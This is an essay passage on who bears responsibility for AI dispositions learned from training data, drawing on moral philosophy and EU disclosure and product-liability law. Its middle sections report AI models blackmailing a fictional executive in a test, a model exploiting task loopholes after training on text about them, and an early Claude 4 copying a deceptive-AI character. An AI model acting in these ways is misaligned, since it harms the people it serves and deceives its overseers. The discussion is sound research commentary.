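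Some dispositions do come mainly from post-training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models on answers to opinion surveys, varying the share of answers that matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, rather than that of another, such as Republicans. Changing the mixture moved a Llama model from never siding with the Democrats to siding with them 99 per cent of the time. The models usually ended up more one-sided than the mixture. The shift was smaller on questions that the training had not covered.

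In other cases, pretraining and post-training both contribute. Many models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and people often blame post-training for rewarding agreement. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this habit in multiple-choice tests to a few components that base models already have. About 200 ordinary example conversations, none containing a misleading suggestion, were enough to bring out the habit in chat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it in 12 of 13 comparisons. Nobody asked for the habit at any stage, but it would have appeared less often in conversation without the developer's choices.

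### What a small deliberate addition does to the four answers

Like the 40 posts about the obscure accordion, the added documents covered a subject that little else in the corpus discussed. Tice and colleagues describe web text about well-behaved AI as rare, so the added documents probably supplied most of the direct evidence on the subject, even though they made up only 1 per cent of the corpus.

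These documents are the clearest exception yet to the view that no one authored the corpus. Tice and colleagues wanted a model that would choose well, commissioned text for that purpose and got such a model, so they meet the condition of design for that disposition. It is harder to say who meets the condition of wording, because language models composed the sentences. The documents are still a specification in the ordinary sense, though most of the corpus around them is not.

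Developers who know of this result and add nothing are like the developer who learns of the toy robot's refusals and keeps the same ten sentences. They can't easily use expense as an excuse, because generating a billion tokens of this text cost the researchers about $500, and half that amount was enough for the late versions.

These results strengthen the curators' claim more, because the same researchers chose the text, how much of it to include and when to use it in training. They also accepted worse performance. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the good examples ran throughout training, and to 47 when they came late. A curator who chose the corpus by score alone would have dropped the examples, so one who keeps them is following her own preference about how the model should behave. The editor of the hundred best-selling poems had no comparable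 preference.

But a curator can claim authorship only of the conduct she thought about. The documents were about deception, power and resistance to control, and the four base models hardly differed on a test of ordinary personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. Olmo 3's fondness for the monarch butterfly also came from pretraining, and probably no one at the Allen Institute wanted it.

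## Who is responsible for dispositions nobody asked for

Probably no one wanted Olmo 3 to favour the monarch butterfly, and no one needs to apologise for it. But an inherited disposition can hurt people. Suppose a company builds the toy model into a hospital trolley. A nurse tells it to stop, but it keeps going, as it does three times in ten, and breaks her foot. She will care more about who should apologise, who should pay and who will make the other trolleys safe than about who authored the ten sentences. Different people may be responsible for each of these.

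### Four kinds of responsibility

People use "responsible" in at least four senses, most of which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished in the 1960s:

- Someone is causally responsible for the injury if it would not have happened without them. The novelists who wrote the three refusals are, and so is whoever sent the nurse down that corridor.
- Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame, which usually requires that they could have prevented the injury and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
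- Someone has a role responsibility if their position gives them a task. The hospital's safety officer has to check the trolleys even if she argued against buying them.
- Someone is legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay. The law sometimes makes people pay who did nothing wrong.

Blame concerns what someone has done, while a duty concerns what they should do next. An engineer who hid the test results and then retired deserves blame but can no longer repair anything. A company that buys the manufacturer the day after the accident has not wronged the nurse, but it has to fix the remaining trolleys.

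### Too many people, or nobody

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known about, and he rejected blaming the whole group, which tends to excuse each member. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who ought to have found out.

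Many people shaped C4. The volunteers who compiled the list of obscene words were thinking of pornography, the lawyers were thinking of liability, and nobody on the team considered the data their job. Saying that everyone wrote the corpus would blame the whole group. If we ask about individuals instead, someone decided to discard every page that contained even one listed word, and that person could first have read a sample of the pages it would remove.

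Sometimes, though, every individual may have a good excuse. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which they lack if they cannot predict what it will do. Makers of ordinary machines can usually predict this, but makers of machines that learn cannot, even in principle, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what those machines do. Matthias thought society would have to live with this gap, because giving up such machines was unrealistic. Inherited dispositions look like good examples of his problem, since nobody can read twenty trillion tokens and work out how the resulting model will behave.

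Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. People decide whether to release a machine whose behavior they cannot predict, and others decide what to demand of those who release it. A zoo, for example, cannot predict when a tiger will attack or who the victim will be, but it knows that tigers attack people, so visitors reasonably hold it responsible for the fence.

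This reply works well when a developer knows what kind of thing might go wrong. It works less well when the developer is like a zoo whose tiger escaped despite the best fence anyone knew how to build. There may be nobody to blame for the escape, though the zoo may still have to pay for the injuries and build a better fence.

### Duties without blame

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people looking for someone to blame often overlook most of those who could help. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she discussed clothes made in sweatshops. A factory owner who mistreats workers is to blame in the ordinary way. A woman who buys a cheap shirt has mistreated nobody, but purchases like hers keep the system going.

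Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to a structure that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it. They need not feel guilty, but they do have to act, usually together, because no shopper can reform an industry alone. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and how easily they can organise with others. Young included the industry's workers, who have little power but a strong interest in change.

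The stranger who explained apologies contributed to a structure of this kind when she posted her answer. Blaming her for a model's behaviour would be absurd, but she might reasonably support a campaign for developers to disclose what they train on, or join a coalition of contributors like the one Wührl and colleagues mention. The comparison with shoppers is imperfect, because she cannot take back a post that a crawler has already copied in the way that a shopper can stop buying shirts. She may also have written it before anyone trained a large language model.

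In a foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that its model of responsibility cannot exclude blame for long. Someone who has a duty to act this year and does nothing deserves some blame for that next year. The objection seems right, but it applies little to the stranger, whose duty is vague and who can do little alone, and more to organisations that could change a corpus or a model and have heard why they should.

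### Control, knowledge and benefit

Thompson's excuses depend on what people could control and what they could know. Young's model adds a third factor, who benefits. The table compares the main candidates on all three.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge of the likely effects | Benefit from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web writers | Their own pages, until someone copies them | Very little, unless they write for models | About the same as any other user |
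| Search companies | Incentives to write certain kinds of page | Some | Large, if they also develop models |
| States that control the press | Official text and what they censor | Growing | More favourable answers |
| Crawl operators | Which pages enter the archive | General | Influence and funding |
| Filter designers | Which pages survive, and how often they recur | Good, if they test their filters | Better models, or recognition |
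| Developers | The choice of corpus, the training and the release | Better than anyone else's | Most of the revenue |

Several of the parties that might be responsible have more than one role. Google runs a search engine, filtered Common Crawl to make C4, and develops models, so it cannot plausibly shift responsibility from one of these roles to another.

A propaganda office deserves blame for misleading its newspaper readers, whether or not its articles also mislead models. It had an excuse for misleading models when nobody knew that its articles did so. That excuse has become weaker since Waight and colleagues published their studies, and it doesn't apply to an office that now writes articles for models to learn from.

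Common Crawl is a harder case. Its director wants developers to change their models "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion", and there is a good argument for this, because a developer can remove pages from the archive but cannot restore pages that Common Crawl left out. But Common Crawl is no longer a minor supplier, having provided more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, according to Baack. The director laughed and asked "What have we done here?" when he talked to Baack about the sudden popularity of language models.

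Baack replies that Common Crawl and developers share the responsibility. Common Crawl could describe the biases of its archive more prominently, give people a formal way to request changes to the crawl, and require developers who train on the archive to disclose how they filtered it. None of these measures would remove any pages. Common Crawl need not filter the archive itself, but it should tell developers what the archive contains.

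Some of his proposals might achieve little. Sebastian Nagel told Orr and Crawford that Common Crawl had no practical way to enforce its terms of use, so a rule about disclosure might depend on goodwill. Another proposal, to let volunteers help choose what the crawler collects, conflicts with the director's wish to leave the archive uncurated.

Baack argues that developers should also look for harmful text other than pornography, and support organisations dedicated solely to filtering. Teams typically build a filter as a step towards training a model and never update it, even when it is heavily criticised. He points out that when filtering is weak, developers have to contain the remaining harmful text during post-training and afterwards, and they rely on moderators who often work in precarious conditions.

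### Who taught Claude to blackmail

A public argument in May 2026 depended on the different senses of "responsible". In Anthropic's test with the fictional executive and his affair, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 96 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. The researchers designed the scenario to put models under pressure, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

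On 8 May, Anthropic said in a post on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". It added that its post-training in that period had neither worsened nor improved the behaviour.

Journalists reported Anthropic's explanation in different ways. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, used the word "responsible" in its headline. Vermes's Futurism article, *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accused the company of blaming the internet for its own poor training, and suggested a critic might ask why it could not simply accept accountability. The Next Web took the explanation to mean that Claude had blackmailed the executive "because we wrote the script", and that the script was in the training data because "we put it there".

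Anthropic's statement was about causes, and stories can be responsible only in that sense, but Vermes treated it as an excuse. The Next Web's "we" combines two groups of people. Some members of the public wrote the stories about evil machines, but Anthropic put those stories in Claude's training data.

The statement is unproven even as a claim about causes. The figures for other companies' models suggest an industry-wide cause. Web text could be that cause, but developers may also have shared a habit of training models mainly for polite conversation, and the figures fit either explanation.

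Anthropic's paper puts more weight on the company's training than the post on X does. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which caused the model to fall back on its pretraining prior, whatever had shaped that prior. Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment Anthropic assessed while training was still going on. Vermes's criticism is therefore fair about the post's emphasis but not about what the company admitted, since the post mentioned post-training and the paper discussed it at length.

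The blame a developer deserves also depends on what it does after finding a fault. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. But Kutasov and colleagues explain how a good score can mislead. They first trained a model on examples of the assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the test, and the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant also gave its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

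Anthropic used scenarios of this kind to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike the training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A developer's duty is to correct the disposition, but training on the test can improve the score while leaving much of the disposition in place. It also makes the test less useful for finding what remains.

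### Whether people should write differently about AI

If stories about evil machines make models worse, perhaps people should stop writing them. A year before the dispute, the researcher Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), warned of this danger in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that a model trained to predict blog posts about how powerful models will have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals, and he called on AI companies to test for this and act quickly if they confirmed it.

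In one of his examples, researchers trained a model on documents about how Claude exploits loopholes in its tasks, and the model became more likely to exploit loopholes itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

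Turner's proposals are for developers, who could remove such text, add more text about AI behaving well, or label documents so that the model learns to treat the bad ones differently. Labelling has an advantage if developers cannot find all the bad text. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problematic text, whereas a model can learn from labelled examples to recognise similar text that nobody labelled.

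In the discussion below *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI's future, asked Turner to say explicitly that people had not been wrong to write about misaligned AI. Turner at first declined, calling it an empirical question because public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and most developers ignored it. He then added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and wrote that he did not think self-censorship could make much difference among trillions of other tokens.

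Another reader defended the writers by laying out three possibilities. If ordinary human text hardly ever makes a model misaligned, the warnings did no harm. If it can, people needed the warnings in order to find out. The warnings were a mistake only if human text is safe except for text about misaligned AI, and even then the damage was done once *2001: A Space Odyssey* existed. That last claim is too quick, because a model trained on one such story may behave differently from a model trained on a million pages about killer robots. But the argument does show that silence is also risky, since developers who had never heard of the problem would have no reason to test for it.

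In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which has an obvious interest in the matter, calls anything it writes a drop in the ocean. It compares relying on everyone's silence to sitting in a self-driving car that chooses its destination from the sum of all human text, and begging people never to write about Death Valley. The group also believes that post-training matters much more than pretraining. The experiments by Tice and colleagues count somewhat against that belief, because the well-behaved model kept its advantage after post-training, but those models were small and had much less post-training than a commercial one.

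A text's influence on a model depends on how much other text in the corpus covers the same subject. One more story about a robot uprising has almost no influence, but a detailed research paper on the misconduct of one named model may have a great deal. This seems to have happened to Anthropic, which had published transcripts from a study in which Claude deceived its trainers in a fictional setting. According to the publication Transformer, an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of the deceptive AI in that study, and Anthropic had to train it not to.

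So novelists and bloggers have no duty to stay silent about AI. But people who publish a lot of material about how a particular model deceives, or how to evade the tests for it, have a modest duty to make that material easy for developers to exclude. One reader of Turner's essay wanted website owners to block crawlers from such discussions, which takes little effort. It also helps security. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, told Transformer that a model that has not read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to get past them, and might make mistakes that give it away. Anthropic was both the writer of its transcripts and the developer of the model, so it could have excluded the transcripts itself.

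### The case for holding developers mainly responsible

The argument that developers bear the main responsibility runs as follows:

1. The main responsibility for a risk belongs to whoever chooses to create it, can measure it and can reduce it.
2. Developers choose to train a model on a scraped corpus and then choose to release it.
3. They can test the model's dispositions before anyone else encounters them.
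4. They can correct what they find by changing the corpus, by post-training or by not releasing the model.
5. Nobody else can do all of this.
6. So developers bear the main responsibility for inherited dispositions.

The argument does not depend on where a disposition came from. A restaurant that serves spoiled fish may have a complaint against the fishmonger, but it is still responsible because it bought the fish, could have smelled it and decided to serve it.

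There is good evidence that developers can correct faults that someone has noticed, since Anthropic and Tice and colleagues both improved their models' conduct with fairly small amounts of added text. Measuring conduct is harder, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that their tests may miss situations in which Claude would do harm. This limits how much blame a careful developer deserves, but it doesn't shift blame to anyone else, because everyone else has even less information.

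A small developer is a harder case. Suppose three people train a small model on FineWeb-Edu and sell it to landlords to answer tenants' letters. The model misunderstands letters written in African American Language, which is rare in FineWeb-Edu. The three developers did not design the dataset's filter, and they cannot afford to build their own corpus.

The model's sellers still chose the corpus and the use. They know that tenants will write to the model in many varieties of English, which Hugging Face did not know when it made the corpus, and testing the model on a few hundred real letters would reveal the problem. If they can't afford to fix it, they can sell the model for something else. Their lack of money excuses them from retraining the model but not from checking that it does the job they advertise. Hugging Face owes its users an accurate description of what the filter removes. If it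 provides one and the sellers ignore it, they bear almost all the responsibility. If Hugging Face has hidden a known fault, it shares the blame.

If the three had instead bought a finished model and adjusted it slightly, they would have had much less control over its dispositions, and most of the responsibility would lie with the company that trained it. So "the developer" in the argument has to mean whoever could have measured and corrected the disposition, which may be two companies.

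Suppose next that a model gives sound advice about medicines, except that it doubles the dose if the user has mentioned a butterfly. Nobody has seen a model do anything like this, and no reasonable test would check for it. The developer could not have known about it, so Matthias would see a responsibility gap here.

If the developer tested its model carefully, no one is to blame for the first injury. But developers know that models acquire some dispositions nobody asked for, even if they can't tell which, so they have a duty to watch for reports, investigate them and be able to withdraw the model quickly. Once a pharmacist reports the problem, a second injury is foreseeable. Arguably, the developer should pay for the first injury even if it isn't to blame, since it makes money from the model and the patient, who only mentioned a butterfly, was not at fault.

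### What the EU makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act addresses training data mainly through disclosure. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Providers have had this duty since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but the summary duty is in force.

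Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider's summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training and every kind of source, including synthetic text. The provider must name the large public datasets it used, describe its own scraping and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of text taken from them. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains. Providers of free, open-source models must publish a summary too. A company that modifies someone else's model need report only the data it added. The fine for failing to comply can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

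The summary would help the woman who wrote about accordions only if her forum supplied enough text to be listed. If it did not, she could ask a provider whether it scraped the forum. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions from rights holders, but they do not have to. Providers also need not reveal the exact mixture of sources, which the Commission treats as a trade secret, even though the mixture weights are among a curator's most direct choices.

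This part of the Act therefore makes developers answerable for describing a corpus, but not for what a model learns from it. It doesn't make Common Crawl answerable, although a provider that uses Common Crawl's archive has to name it. The Commission hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study a model's risks, and that companies building on a model will check how diverse its data was. A list of domains gives them some idea of where to look, but connecting a site to a disposition still takes expensive experiments.

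### When a developer has to pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats an AI system's developer as its manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

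The nurse with the broken foot would have a strong claim. She would need to show that the trolley was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the refusals came from novels. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. She would therefore not need the experiments that researchers need to trace a disposition to its source.

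The company could not reduce what it owes her by blaming the novelists, because the directive rules out reductions for third parties' contributions to the harm. It would also struggle to defend itself by claiming that the refusals were unexpected because, according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

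The manufacturer does have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew. The developer of the model that doubles doses would probably try this defence. It could argue that no known method would have found the connection with butterflies, and the patient could reply that anyone who typed the right sentence would have found it. New knowledge also counts against the developer for as long as it can update the model. Member states may exclude the defence for certain products, so the answer could vary by country.

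The people who supplied the text are mostly safe from such claims. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told its readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the right time was a few minutes. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gives the same advice is harder to classify, since the system is a product but its advice looks like information.

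Whether a corpus supplier could be liable is less certain. The directive covers manufacturers of defective components, which it defines as any items, even intangible ones, built into a product. A lawyer might argue that this includes a corpus, but a corpus consists of information, and the finished model does not contain it the way a trolley contains a wheel. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's faults and the people who gave it away are not. If courts treat corpora the same way, the three people with the model for landlords would be liable for any harm covered by the directive that FineWeb-Edu's faults caused.

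Many inherited dispositions cause no harm that the directive covers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves. A tenant whose letter the model misunderstands therefore has no claim, and neither does a reader it misinforms about China's government. A real executive could claim if the blackmail made him ill, but not just because his marriage ended.

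The new rules may also start unevenly. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) found in June that many had made little progress. In Germany, the new rules for apps, software and AI systems take effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). EU directives generally bind private companies only through national law, so a nurse in Vienna may have to rely on older rules for a while.

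The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue when an AI company or user was at fault, including over some kinds of harm that the product rules leave out, but it has since withdrawn the proposal. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for trying again in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. By late October the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to try again, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," one Green member said. The comparison fits the hospital trolley well, but it is harder to apply to a model that calls China a democracy, because the model appears to be working normally and most users would never know they had something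 to complain about.
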